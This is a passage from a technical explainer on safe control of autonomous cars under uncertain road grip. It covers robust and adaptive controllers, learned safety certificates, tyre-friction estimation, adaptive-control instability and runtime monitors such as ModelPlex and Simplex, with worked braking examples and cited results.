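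Checking every environment separately would take too long when there are many. But most environments in a large family are nearly identical, and an action often has the same effect in thousands of them. The verification program represents each shared effect once, which allowed Galesloot and colleagues to handle a problem with about 131,000 environments. The best existing method they tried could train on only ten of these environments, and it reached 64% of the new method's worst-case performance on the full set. The new method reached 91% when it trained on the same ten. On two smaller problems, with 140 and 1,600 environments, some existing methods did slightly better than the new one.

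The resulting controller may not be the best possible, but the verification step guarantees a limit on how badly it can perform by finding its worst result over every environment in the family.

### Training across randomised conditions

Training in a randomly chosen environment on each run takes less computation than searching for the worst one. Robotics researchers call this domain randomisation. A program might give the simulated road a new friction coefficient on every run, much as Venkataraman and Seiler varied the strength of the commands. A controller that performs well across all these runs is likely to tolerate a wider range of conditions than one trained on a single road.

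Galesloot and colleagues compared selecting environments at random with their own method. On the problem with 140 environments, random selection did nearly as well, probably because it often picked a useful environment. On the problem with 131,000 environments, random selection's worst-case performance was much lower and fluctuated widely during training.

Random training improves average performance, and a rare condition has little effect on the average. If 1% of the training roads in the brake-test example are wet, a car that always drives normally has an average risk of 0.003. This is within the limit, so training is unlikely to change the car's behaviour much, even though its risk on a wet road is 0.2. Some programs instead train on the worst sampled environment, or on the worst few per cent. This puts more weight on rare conditions, but only on those that the samples include.

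In either case, success in training doesn't prove that the controller will work in new conditions. According to Schnitzer and colleagues, no existing program that trains controllers this way provides a guarantee for environments not used in training. The controller may have adapted to peculiarities of the training set, and Rickard and colleagues warn that unlimited memory makes this more likely. The remedy is to freeze the controller and test it on a fresh set of conditions, as in the verification step for the drone. The designer can use any training method, as long as the verification conditions play no part in the training.

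### The price of caution

A robust controller behaves in good conditions as if they might be bad, so one extreme condition can determine its behaviour in all the others. The car that is limited to 21.9 m/s takes 76 minutes to travel 100 kilometres, even on sunny days, compared with 67 minutes at 25 m/s. If the designer adds black ice with a μ of 0.1 to the set of conditions, the limit falls to 10.4 m/s and the same trip takes 2 hours and 41 minutes all year round.

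Rickard and colleagues compared a single robust drone controller with a set of controllers, each designed for a different wind. The single controller guaranteed a success probability of 0.195, and the specialised controllers raised this to 0.301. But using them depends on knowing the wind. When the researchers designed a controller for one randomly chosen wind and used it in another, it fell short of its guaranteed performance 75% of the time.

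For some sets of conditions, no single controller is good enough, even though each condition has a controller that works. Suppose the car is travelling at 25 m/s when it detects the lorry 60 metres ahead. In the first environment, the road is dry and the next lane is occupied, so the car must brake. In the second, the road is wet and the next lane is free, so braking would fail and the car must swerve. If the car cannot tell which environment it is in, either choice causes a collision in one of them, and choosing at random with equal odds gives it only a 50% chance of avoiding a collision in each.

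The car could have avoided this dilemma by approaching at 21.9 m/s, because it could then have stopped on either road. A robust controller may therefore exist from one starting state but not from another. When none exists, the designer can give the controller a way to gather information before it commits to an action, accept a weaker requirement or remove a condition from the set.

### Conditions outside the set

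A car can still encounter conditions left out of the set its controller was designed for. If the car designed for a μ of at least 0.5 meets black ice with a μ of 0.15, it approaches the lorry at 21.9 m/s and hits it at about 18 m/s.

A set estimated from data may exclude the true condition by chance. An exercise in Grand-Clément's notes shows that if the set contains the true transition probabilities with a probability of at least 95%, the controller achieves its promised performance with a probability of at least 95%. A larger set raises this probability but makes the controller more cautious. The result assumes that the data come from one true model that does not change, so measurements from one summer can produce a precise set that excludes winter.

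A controller that learns can make a different mistake. Suppose its list of environments contains only "dry" and "wet", and the car is on ice. The two probabilities must add up to one, so as evidence of poor grip accumulates, the controller may assign almost all the probability to "wet". It then drives at a speed that is safe on a wet road but too fast for ice. More braking tests would only raise the probability of "wet", because the controller cannot represent the possibility that both descriptions are wrong.

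## Controllers that adjust to measured conditions

A robust controller drives cautiously enough for rain even when the road is dry. With a view of 60 metres, a car that could measure grip could approach at up to 27.0 m/s where μ is 0.8 and slow to 21.9 m/s only where μ is 0.5. To do this safely, it needs a certificate for every condition and a reliable way to identify the current one.

### A certificate with grip as an input

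For the stationary obstacle, the certificate is the gap *G* minus the stopping distance, so it already contains μ:

*V*(*G*, *v*; μ) = *G* − *v*τ − *v*²/(2μ*g*)

The semicolon separates the state, which the controller can influence, from the condition, which it cannot. Each value of μ gives a different safe set.

Most driving problems have no such formula. For a car that must stay on a winding road, a program has to compute *V* backwards from the end of a chosen period. Let ℓ(*x*) be the margin in state *x* at this moment, such as the distance to the edge of the road, which is negative once the car has left it. At the last step, *V* equals ℓ. At every earlier step *k*,

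*V*(*x*, *k*; μ) = min{ ℓ(*x*), max over *u* of [ min over *d* of *V*(*f*(*x*, *u*, *d*; μ), *k* + 1; μ) ] }

As in the design of a robust controller, the program picks the action *u* that gives the largest future margin under the worst disturbances *d*. The outer minimum takes the smaller of that margin and the present one, because a car that is off the road now is unsafe even if it could return later. *V* is therefore the smallest margin the car will have during the period if it acts as well as possible against the worst disturbances. Grip affects the calculation through *f*, which gives the next state, and μ stays constant throughout.

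A safety filter uses the measured μ to test possible commands. It accepts a command if the predicted *V* after a time Δ*t* is at least (1 − γΔ*t*)*V* and not below zero, where γ is a constant chosen by the designer. If γ is 3 and Δ*t* is 0.05 seconds, *V* can shrink by at most 15% in that time. The car can therefore approach the edge of its safe set quickly when it is far away but only slowly when it is close. The filter applies the accepted command closest to the one from the driver or main controller.

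### One certificate for many levels of grip

Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, trained a neural network to approximate *V* for many conditions at once. Its inputs are the state of the car, the shape of the track for the next 254 metres, a μ between 0.4 and 2.0, and the size of the disturbances to allow for. The calculation covers the next 12 seconds and requires the car's centre of gravity to stay between the edges of the track. At each moment the filter tests 129 commands, and if none passes, a recovery controller trained along with the certificate takes over.

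In simulation, they paired the filter with a racing controller that they had deliberately tuned badly, so that without a filter it left the track in every trial. They compared their certificate, which received the true μ, with one built only for a μ of 0.92. Each column below gives results from 30 trials per certificate on tracks that both had seen in training:

| True μ | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
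|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a violation, certificate for 0.92 only | 100% | 100% | 0% | 33% | 57% | 53% |
| Trials with a violation, certificate given the true μ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average speed with the true μ (m/s) | 5.8 | 9.5 | 13.3 | 15.1 | 17.0 | 19.0 |

The certificate with μ as an input also had no violations on 11 unseen tracks. The car drove only 0.7% to 2% faster when the researchers trained a separate certificate for each value of μ instead of using one network for all levels of grip.

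The failures on the left of the table are expected from the stopping example, because the filter assumes the car has more grip than it does. The failures on the right are less obvious, because a car with more grip than expected can always stop for a lorry. But a car at speed in a bend also has to steer accurately. According to Sahin and colleagues, the filter intervenes as though grip were scarce, and its cautious commands can themselves take the car off the track. One likely reason is that the tyres turn the car more sharply than the filter's model predicts.

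The range of grip is a poor match for bad weather. Müller and Müller's braking tests on ordinary roads found a μ of 0.5 to 1.05, so the three right-hand columns are for more grip than an ordinary car is likely to have. The lowest value tested is 0.4, well above the values for snow and ice. The certificate is also learned and unproved, so the zeros are only test results. A filter that fails in 9% of trials would have about a 6% chance of completing 30 trials without a failure.

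### What happens when the assumed grip is wrong

Those results depend on giving the filter the true μ. Sahin and colleagues also tested it with wrong values, using 81 combinations of true and assumed μ between 0.52 and 1.32. Errors of up to about 0.10 caused no violations, but violations rose quickly with larger errors. With a true μ of 0.92, an error of 0.20 caused violations in 40% of trials if the assumed value was too low and 43% if it was too high. An error of 0.30 in either direction caused them in about 90% of trials.

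On more slippery roads, overestimating grip is much worse than underestimating it. With a true μ of 0.72, the car left the track in 73% of trials when the filter used 0.92, and in 17% when it used 0.52. Rain makes overestimation the more likely error, because the filter keeps using the dry value until it detects the change.

One precaution is to use the lowest *V* for any μ within 10% of the assumed value. This version also had no violations, but on the new tracks with a μ of 0.6 it averaged 8.2 m/s, compared with 8.9 m/s for the ordinary version. Sahin and colleagues call it robust, but it covers only a narrow band around a known μ. The study did not include a controller robust to any μ from 0.4 to 2.0 without knowing which applied, so it doesn't show how much a car gains by adjusting instead of always preparing for the worst.

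The researchers also tested the filter in a full-size electric car. A professional driver tried to steer off an oval test course at up to 20.8 m/s, and the filter changed the driver's commands 84% of the time. The car's centre stayed within the boundaries in every session, even though its measured acceleration sometimes differed from the model's prediction by around 3 m/s². But the pavement was dry, with an identified μ of 0.92, and the filter was given assumed μ values only from 0.80 to 1.00. In simulation, the first failures came at assumed values of 0.72 and 1.12, which were not tried on the car. The car tests therefore support the filter's handling of small errors in μ on a dry surface, but they did not test it in rain.

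### Choosing a manoeuvre on ice

The filter in *Policy Library CBF* computes its certificate while the car is driving. It has a small library of manoeuvres: brake as hard as possible, change lane left, change lane right, or carry on. At each step it simulates every manoeuvre for the next three seconds, using the current estimate of grip and the obstacles detected so far, and discards any that would cause a collision. For each remaining manoeuvre, it works out which commands would keep that manoeuvre safe. It selects the manoeuvre with the widest range of safe commands and changes the main controller's command only as much as needed to bring it within that range.

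In the black-ice test, obstacles block one or two lanes of a three-lane road. The table shows the number of failures in 100 trials at a target speed of 10 m/s. Failures include collisions and cases in which a filter found no permitted command. For the filters with a single manoeuvre, the table gives the best result among four designs.

| Manoeuvres available | Failures | Computing time per step |
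|---|---|---|
| Braking only | 62% | 23.2 ms |
| Left lane change only | 30% | 4.0 ms |
| Right lane change only | 14% | 4.0 ms |
| All four, choosing the smallest immediate change of command | 34% | 19.4 ms |
| All four, choosing the widest range of commands | 0% | 5.9 ms |
| All four, with an older method that solves a separate problem for each | 0% | 493.5 ms |

The rule of choosing the smallest immediate change performed badly even with all four manoeuvres available. In a related test, a robot following this rule in a corridor tended to continue on its route until it had too little room to escape. The older method was as safe on the ice as the new one, but it took almost half a second per step, which is too slow for a car that has to react within that time.

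Steering helps because the distance needed to swerve grows more slowly with speed than the distance needed to stop. Moving one lane (3.5 metres) sideways at the limit of the tyres' grip takes √(2 × 3.5/(μ*g)) seconds. On the ice, where μ is 0.25, that is 1.7 seconds, or 17 metres at 10 m/s, while braking takes 20 metres. At 25 m/s on a wet road with a μ of 0.5, swerving takes 30 metres and braking takes 64. These figures leave out reaction time and the distance needed to straighten up, and they assume that the next lane is free. The simulated car also brakes with only its rear wheels, so the test exaggerates the advantage of steering over braking.

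The library has to contain a suitable manoeuvre. *Policy Library CBF* proves that a manoeuvre in the library is safe if it always stays less than a given distance from some possible manoeuvre that would clear every obstacle by that distance. In a warehouse test with a simulated drone, increasing the number of escape directions from 4 to 64 reduced failures from 8% to none.

The ice test used a highway setting but went no faster than 10 m/s (36 km/h), so it did not cover normal highway speeds. A manoeuvre that is safe for three seconds may also leave the vehicle in a position from which it cannot continue safely. The filter guarantees safety indefinitely only if every manoeuvre ends in a state known to be safe and the road and obstacles do not change.

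### Inferring the condition from the system's own movements

A filter that takes μ as an input needs a value for it. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, avoid estimating physical quantities separately. Their simulated robots get a new combination of gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction at the start of each run. Before training the controller, a program learns several basis functions *g*₁ to *gₖ*, each of which turns a state and an action into a prediction. During a run, the robot predicts its next state as a weighted sum:

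next state = *b*₁*g*₁(*s*, *a*) + … + *bₖgₖ*(*s*, *a*)

It chooses the weights *b* that best fit its recent movements. If it has been sliding further than usual, the weights shift towards functions that predict sliding. The controller and the safety filter, which the paper calls a shield, both use these weights as a description of the environment they are in.

When the robot is near an obstacle, the shield samples several actions from the controller, predicts where each would lead, and subtracts a margin for prediction errors. A method called conformal prediction sets the margin from past prediction errors. In its basic form, with 100 recorded errors and a permitted failure rate of 2%, the margin is the second-largest error. The shield subtracts this margin twice, once for the robot's position and once for the obstacle's. If no sampled action passes, the shield takes the one with the best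 score.

Kwon and colleagues prove a limit on the long-run share of unsafe steps. If the prediction error exceeds the margin in at most a share δ of steps, and the robot has no acceptable action in a share ε of steps, the limit is δ + ε(1 − δ). With a δ of 2% and an ε of 5%, that is 6.9%. If ε were zero, the limit would still be 2%, which would allow a robot that acts ten times a second to be unsafe once every five seconds on average. Such a limit suits a robot that can touch an obstacle without serious harm, but it is far too weak for a car.

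In the experiments, all run in simulation, the base controller knew the true parameters, while the adaptive controller had to infer them. Kwon and colleagues tested four versions of their combined method, which sampled 5, 10, 20 or 50 actions, on eight tasks. In every task, at least one version spent a smaller share of steps in violation than the base controller, but all four did so in only two tasks. In one of those two, where a robot must reach a target without hitting obstacles, the share fell from 2.50% to between 1.96% and 2.34%. Sampling more actions did not consistently help. The researchers also report a good balance of safety and performance when the parameters lay outside the training range, at 0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5 times their normal values.

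The shield is weakest at the start of a run. For the first 100 steps, it collects prediction errors and applies no margin, although that is when the robot has the least information about its new environment. A car travelling at 25 m/s and making ten decisions a second would cover 250 metres in those 100 steps. The parameters never change during a run, so the tests also don't cover a car that drives from a dry road onto a wet one.

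### Keeping the probability of safety above a threshold

Wang and colleagues represent uncertainty about grip explicitly. Their controller has a probability distribution for μ, described by a mean and a standard deviation. From this it calculates Ψ, the probability that the car will stay within its lane limits over a set period, averaged over both random disturbances and the possible values of μ. With a required probability of 1 − ε, the controller may choose only actions for which

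expected change in Ψ per second ≥ −*a*(Ψ − (1 − ε))

where *a* is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose the requirement is 0.9, Ψ is 0.95, *a* is 1 and the controller acts every 0.2 seconds. The action may then lower Ψ by at most 0.01. When Ψ has fallen to 0.9, it may not lower it at all. Wang and colleagues prove that if the car starts above the threshold and every action meets this condition, the expected value of Ψ stays above the threshold.

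A short plan is therefore enough. On simulated icy roads, two other adaptive controllers failed to keep the lane when they planned two seconds ahead and succeeded when they planned four seconds ahead. The new controller succeeded with both plan lengths, because Ψ already summarises the risk beyond the end of the plan. Wang and colleagues then varied the road, the initial estimate, the measurement noise and the permitted distance from the lane centre across 108 settings, and classified only 37 as feasible. In the other 71, every method had a safety probability below 0.3 because the car started in too difficult a position. The guarantee does not apply to such starts.

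In another test, a user gives instructions in ordinary English and a large language model converts them into settings, including the initial estimate of grip. Users wrongly said that an icy road was dry, so the initial estimates averaged 0.82 to 0.90. Measurements brought the estimate down to about 0.35, within the true range of 0.3 to 0.4. On the first run, the car was within 3 metres of the lane centre for 94% to 100% of the time, depending on the language model. On the second run, it was within that distance the whole time with every model. The result shows that measurements can correct a wrong initial estimate, but the test was lenient because the cars in these experiments started at 20 km/h and a car 3 metres from the centre of an ordinary lane has already left it.

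Ψ is also only as good as the distribution for μ. Suppose the car's estimate has a standard deviation σ and a measurement *M* of grip has a standard deviation *s*. The new estimate is then

old estimate + *w*(*M* − old estimate), where *w* = σ²/(σ² + *s*²)

Wang and colleagues tried values of 0.05 and 0.3 for both standard deviations. If a car's estimate of μ is 0.8 with a σ of 0.05 and it gets a reading of 0.5 with an *s* of 0.3, *w* is 0.027 and the estimate falls only to 0.79. At one reading every 0.2 seconds, the estimate would take 36 readings of 0.5, or 7.2 seconds, to reach 0.65. With a σ of 0.3 and an *s* of 0.05, a single reading would bring it down to 0.51.

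The formula assumes that μ is fixed, so σ shrinks with every reading. After 100 precise readings on a dry road, which take 20 seconds, σ is about 0.005 and the next reading has a weight of 1%. If the car then enters a wet patch, the estimate takes another 100 readings to move halfway to the new value, and at 25 m/s the car covers 500 metres in that time. The usual remedy is to add a little uncertainty at every step, which keeps the weight of new readings from becoming too small. The estimate then responds faster to rain, but also more to noise.

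### Why grip is hard to measure

The update formula treats *M* as a direct measurement of grip, but cars have no instrument for this, so grip has to be estimated from how the tyres behave. When a car corners, the slip angle is the angle between the direction a tyre points and the direction it travels. As this angle grows, the sideways force increases, at first almost in proportion and then more slowly, until it levels off at μ times the load. The force depends strongly on μ only at larger slip angles, as it approaches this limit.

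The tyre model in *Policy Library CBF* shows how strong the effect is. Let *F*max be μ times the load, α the slip angle and *C* the tyre's stiffness. Without braking, the force is

*F* = *F*max[1 − (1 − *z*)³], where *z* = *C* tan α/(3*F*max)

In a gentle bend, the tyres might push sideways with a tenth of their load. If their stiffness is the same on both roads, the slip angle is then only 3% larger on a road with a μ of 0.5 than on one with a μ of 0.8. Because the angle itself is small, measurement noise can easily hide this difference. If the tyres push with four-tenths of their load, the difference is 26%. Grip is therefore easiest to estimate when the tyres are close to sliding.

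According to *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026), this is a common problem for methods that infer friction from a car's motion, because friction is only weakly observable until the tyre reaches its peak force. Some methods classify the road from the slope of the first, nearly straight part of the curve, which in practice varies somewhat with the surface, and then assign a typical μ. Others fit a complete tyre model to the car's accelerations, or wait for signs that the force has stopped rising. *IMU-Centric Moving Horizon Estimation for Lateral Dynamics Estimation Across Vehicles* (2026) derives a similar condition. The tyres on both axles must be slipping noticeably before the greatest sideways force at each axle can be calculated.

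Without enough load, the grip estimate can be dangerously high. *Bayesian Optimization-based Tire Parameter and Uncertainty Estimation for Real-World Data* (2025) fitted tyre curves to simulated data that covered varying amounts of the curve. When the data stopped short of the peak, the fitted curve rose far above the tyre's true maximum. A filter using that curve would overestimate grip, which was worse than underestimating it in Sahin and colleagues' trials on slippery surfaces.

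Friction estimates can be fairly accurate in favourable conditions. *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) tested a one-tenth-scale car indoors on tile and cardboard. The program detects slip by comparing commanded and measured speeds, and estimates the friction coefficient from the highest acceleration reached without slip. Its estimates were within 5% to 10% of force gauge measurements. The paper leaves outdoor asphalt and wet surfaces to future work, so errors on a wet road could be larger.

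If the car in the running example brakes at the last moment, overestimating grip by 10% will make it hit the lorry. To allow for such an error, the car can divide every estimate by 1.1. When μ is 0.5 and the estimate is correct, this increases the required gap from 76.2 to 82.6 metres.

Stopping safely requires only a lower limit on μ, not its exact value. If a car has just braked at 0.5*g* without sliding, μ was at least 0.5 at that spot. But passengers and drivers behind would not tolerate such braking every few hundred metres, and gentler driving gives a weaker limit. A car that underestimates the grip may therefore drive too gently to ever correct its estimate.

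### Slowing down before a wet patch

Tyre measurements also describe only the road under the car, but the car has to stop on the road ahead. Suppose it is travelling at 25 m/s on a dry road with a μ of 0.8 and approaches a wet patch with a μ of 0.5. It detects lorries at 60 metres, so to stop in time on the wet surface it must not exceed 21.9 m/s.

To slow from 25 to 21.9 m/s on the dry road, the car travels 12.5 metres before it starts braking and another 9.3 metres while braking hard. It therefore has to detect the patch at least 22 metres ahead, or 37 metres if it brakes at a more comfortable 0.3*g*.

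If the car detects the patch only when its wheels reach it, it will hit a lorry standing between about 20 and 76 metres into the patch. The car sees a nearer lorry early enough to do more than half of its braking on the dry road, and it has room to stop for a more distant one after noticing the lack of grip. Even perfect measurement of μ at the edge of the patch would not prevent these collisions.

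A car that recognises the wet patch 22 metres ahead can still crash. If a lorry stands 38 metres into the patch, the lorry comes into view just as the car recognises the patch. The car brakes as hard as it can, first on the dry surface and then on the wet one, and hits the lorry at about 10 m/s. To be able to stop for a lorry anywhere in the patch, the car has to recognise the patch about 40 metres ahead. It could use a camera, a weather report or a warning from another car, but each gives only indirect evidence of grip.

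A certificate with a single value of μ cannot properly represent a dry road with a wet patch ahead. Sahin and colleagues hold μ constant for the full 12-second calculation, and a car at 25 m/s travels 300 metres in that time. If the filter uses the dry value before the patch, it overestimates how well the car can stop. Using the wet value early solves the problem for a car that only has to brake in a straight line. In a bend at the limit of grip, however, the filter would then assume too little grip, and in their simulations underestimating μ by 0.30 caused violations in about 90% of trials with a μ of 0.92. A better certificate would take the expected grip at each point of the road ahead as its input, but it would have to be trained and tested on many more conditions.

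### When adaptation makes a system unstable

Adjustment can also do harm when nothing outside the car has changed. An adaptive controller changes its settings in response to its errors. These changes affect the system's behaviour, which produces new errors, so the adjustment is itself a feedback loop and can become unstable.

The lane-keeping car that corrects a fixed multiple *k* of its offset at each step illustrates the danger. Suppose the designer does not know the best *k* and has the controller find it by adding a tenth of the squared offset to *k* after every step. In the designer's model, which has no gusts or delays, a car that starts near the centre with a *k* of 0.5 soon loses its offset, and *k* settles. On the real car, each correction uses a measurement that is one step old, so the offset grows without limit once *k* exceeds 1, although the model is stable up to 2. If gusts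 keep the typical offset at 0.3 metres, *k* rises by about 0.009 per step and passes 1 after 56 steps. The growing offset then makes *k* rise faster.

*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed that the adaptive algorithms of the time could become unstable when a system differed from the model used to design them. Designers had proved the algorithms stable for systems that matched the model exactly. Real systems also have fast responses that the model leaves out, such as the lag of a motor or a valve, and unmeasurable disturbances. The paper identified two parts of the adaptive loop that can amplify a signal without limit. As a result, a command that oscillates at certain frequencies can drive the controller into a range where the omitted responses make the system unstable. When Rohrs and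 colleagues published a journal version in 1985, the editor wrote that the paper had been causing discussion for years and added a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström.

Critics could reply that the counterexample showed a fault in particular algorithms, not in adaptation itself. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) describes two lines of research that followed, one on how the original designs become unstable and one on changing the rule that adjusts the settings. One such change is projection, which keeps each setting within limits fixed in advance. In the lane-keeping example, a limit of 0.8 on *k* would stop it from reaching the unstable range.

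*Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proves that projection keeps a simple adaptive system bounded under any command, for a class of responses left out of the model that includes the one in the counterexample. It describes most earlier replies to the counterexample as qualitative or valid only near a particular operating point. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* (Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues) gives a similar result for linear systems in which the controller can measure the whole state.

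Such proofs again depend on assumptions about what the model omits. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) extends them to a broad class of nonlinear systems with random noise, provided the omitted effects stay below a threshold relative to the size of the system's signals. A larger neural network may omit less of the system's behavior, but it can also lower the threshold.

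A system can be bounded and still unsafe. With *k* limited to 0.8 and the same one-step delay, the lane-keeping car's offset cannot grow forever, but an unlucky sequence of gusts of up to 0.3 metres can still push the car more than 2 metres from the centre, and it has only 1 metre to spare. Capping *k* at a lower value would help, but the designer would need to know about the delay to choose that value. Making the controller adapt more slowly would keep brief disturbances from changing *k* much, but the car would also travel further on a wet road before the controller adjusted.

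## Detecting that the assumptions have failed

An adaptive controller needs a value for μ at every moment. A runtime monitor has the simpler task of checking whether an assumption still holds, for example that μ is at least 0.8. If the assumption fails, the system switches to a fallback, such as slowing down, pulling over or asking a person to take control.

The argument for monitoring has three premises:

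1. When an assumption fails, the failure shows in what the system observes.
2. It shows early enough for the system to act.
3. The system has a fallback that is safe in the new conditions.

If all three conditions are true, the original proof guarantees the car's safety while its assumptions hold, and the fallback protects the car afterwards. Rain can make any of the three conditions false.

### Failures that the car observes late or never

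Two environments can produce identical observations even though the assumption holds in only one of them. Any monitor then gives the same output in both, so it either raises a false alarm in one or misses the failure in the other. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) makes this argument about mobile networks, where an attacker can falsify measurements to make two different situations look the same. A similar problem arises when a car drives gently in rain, because its tyres behave almost identically on wet and dry roads until they have to produce large forces.

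Camera failures can be just as hard to notice. A detector that misses a pedestrian gives the same output as it would on an empty road. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) point out in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* that such a miss goes unnoticed while the car is driving. One remedy is to run several detectors and treat disagreement between them as a warning. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) measured this disagreement and found that fog and the height of the sun affected detection more than other weather conditions did. In one clear-weather case, another vehicle partly hid a stop sign, and the detectors disagreed widely when the sign was between about 26 and 11 metres away. On a wet road with a μ of 0.5, a car can stop within 26 metres only from 49 km/h or less, so at higher speeds this warning would come too late.

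Suppose the example car is travelling at 25 m/s and can detect the lorry at 100 metres, but plans to brake at 52.3 metres, which is enough on a dry road. The road is wet, and the car needs 76.2 metres. A monitor has 0.95 seconds after the car detects the lorry to report the loss of grip. If the monitor takes 1.5 seconds, the car hits the lorry at 11.6 m/s. After 1.9 seconds, the report makes no difference because the car has already begun to brake. If the car can detect the lorry only at 60 metres, the monitor has to report the loss of grip before the car detects the lorry.

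*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers write down, for each monitored assumption, the signal that reveals a failure, how often the signal updates, the threshold, the response, the deadline for that response and who has the authority to resolve the event. The deadline, which is easy to leave out, depends on speed. The paper also warns that monitors can fail, for example because their information is out of date or they raise so many alerts that people stop responding.

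### Fallbacks that rely on the failed assumption

The safety proof for hard braking, the obvious fallback, may itself assume a dry road. If a monitor detects that μ has fallen below 0.8 and switches to a manoeuvre that is safe only when μ is at least 0.8, the only benefit is that the manoeuvre starts earlier. In the black-ice simulation in *Policy Library CBF*, a filter that could only brake failed in 62% of trials.

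Other fallbacks have the same weakness. A car that pulls over because its camera is dirty may need that camera to find the edge of the road. Stopping in the lane doesn't require a camera, but in fog it leaves a stationary car in the path of drivers who can't see it. Detecting a hazard also doesn't help if the car then responds badly, as when a Waymo taxi detected floodwater and drove on.

The safest fallback for poor grip is to slow down before any obstacle appears, while gentle braking is enough. This works only if the monitor detects the wet road early, so a late warning can leave the car with no safe fallback.

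### ModelPlex: monitors derived from the proof

A designer who writes a monitor by hand may check the wrong thing. ModelPlex, a method developed by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives the monitor from the model that the proof is about. It works as follows:

1. The engineer proves the model safe in a theorem prover such as KeYmaera X.
2. A program writes a logical formula that is true of two successive states only if the model could go from the first to the second.
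3. The program simplifies the formula, by steps that are themselves proofs, until it contains only arithmetic on measured quantities.
4. During operation, the monitor puts the latest measurements into the formula. If the formula is false, the system has done something the proof does not cover, and the fallback takes over.

ModelPlex can also produce a monitor that checks each command before the car carries it out, and another that allows for limited disturbances until the next check.

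Suppose the example car checks its speed every 0.1 seconds. The model assumes a μ of at least 0.8, so under full braking the speed has to fall by at least 0.785 m/s per step. On a road with a μ of 0.5 it falls by only 0.49 m/s, so the formula is false after one step. By then the lorry is 37.3 metres away and the car needs another 61.2 metres to stop. If each speed reading can be off by up to 0.2 m/s, the monitor has to compare readings three steps apart to be sure of catching the difference without false alarms, which takes 0.3 seconds.

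The formula gives no warning until the car brakes hard. A car slowing gently at 1 m/s² loses 0.1 m/s per step on either road, which fits the model. ModelPlex establishes that the car's behavior so far is consistent with the proof, but the safety of the next stop depends on grip the car has not yet used.

Some monitors check the car's state, not the assumption. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) builds a monitor for adaptive cruise control from a curve of speed against distance. Its enforcement program issues corrective commands to prevent violations. The monitor can catch a faulty controller but, like the dry-road certificate, it can't show that the curve itself is wrong.

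Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle. *SENTIL* (2026) describes a two-hour, 87 km drive on city streets and highways in which a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, inexpensive computer, checked 60 specifications about 85 times a second without missing a deadline. It flagged 23 violations, three of them in dense merging traffic, when the calculated probability of avoiding a collision fell too low. This count of alarms does not give a detection rate.

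### Introspective environment modelling

ModelPlex starts with a model of the environment. Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, starts with the car, because a designer may not even know which objects the environment contains. A program analyses the car's controller and sensors and works out an assumption under which the car meets its requirement. The assumption has to satisfy three criteria:

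- The car can check it from its own sensor readings, ideally with an amount of time and memory that does not grow during the trip.
- It fails at least *T* seconds before the car would violate its requirement.
- It is the weakest assumption that satisfies the other two, so the car does not give up control unnecessarily.

In Seshia's example, an automated car travels at 20 m/s beside a slow line of five other cars, any of which might change lane. Seshia assumes a braking distance of 40 metres. The three furthest cars are beyond that distance, so their movement needs no limit. The automated car is safe if the nearest car moves sideways at less than 1 m/s and the next at less than 0.5 m/s. It can measure both speeds with its lidar, and it recalculates the limits at every step.

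The example also relies on an assumption that the monitor does not check. Seshia notes that the braking distance varies from about 24 to 48 metres with the road surface, but the monitor checks only the other cars' sideways speeds. A braking distance of 40 metres from 20 m/s requires a μ of at least 0.51. On a wetter road the third car might matter too, but the monitored condition would not change. The example allows 2 seconds for the stop, but a car that brakes evenly from 20 m/s over 40 metres takes 4 seconds, which gives its neighbours more time to move into its path.

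The last two criteria conflict. A car that sees the lorry at 100 metres and brakes at once needs a μ of only 0.36 to stop from 25 m/s. If the designer wants one second of warning, the car must be able to stop within 75 metres, and the assumption becomes a μ of at least 0.51. Two seconds of warning raise it to 0.85. The dry road in the running example has a μ of 0.8, so a monitor that checks for 0.85 would raise an alarm on every trip.

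People need more warning than software does. Seshia's second example is a car following another that must hand control to its driver when a third vehicle is about to block its view. The program has to find an assumption whose failure comes early enough for the driver to respond.

### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

Simplex is the best-known arrangement for acting on a monitor's output. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* traces it to work by Seto and colleagues and by Sha. Simplex works like the safety filter with a backup controller described earlier. At each step, a switch checks whether a simple, proved baseline controller could still keep the system safe after the advanced, unproved one acts for one more step. If not, the baseline takes over.

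Whether the switch happens in time depends on the conditions for which the designer verified the baseline. If the designer assumed that the baseline can brake at 0.8*g*, and the switch checks every 0.1 seconds, the car can continue at 25 m/s until it is about 55 metres from the lorry. On a road with a μ of 0.5, it then brakes too late and hits the lorry at roughly 15 m/s. If the designer verified the baseline for a μ of 0.5, the switch happens at about 79 metres and the car stops in time.

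The second design doesn't need to measure grip, because its baseline is a robust controller. The advanced controller is unrestricted far from obstacles, so the caution reduces performance less than it would if the robust controller drove all the time. But the car has to detect the lorry at 79 metres or approach more slowly, and the design would still fail on black ice.

Later researchers have relaxed the original requirements of Simplex. According to *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Phan and colleagues extended it to neural controllers, and Mehmood and colleagues removed the need to verify the baseline controller in advance by deciding at run time whether to switch. A run-time check can use the latest information about the road, but its result is only as reliable as its model.

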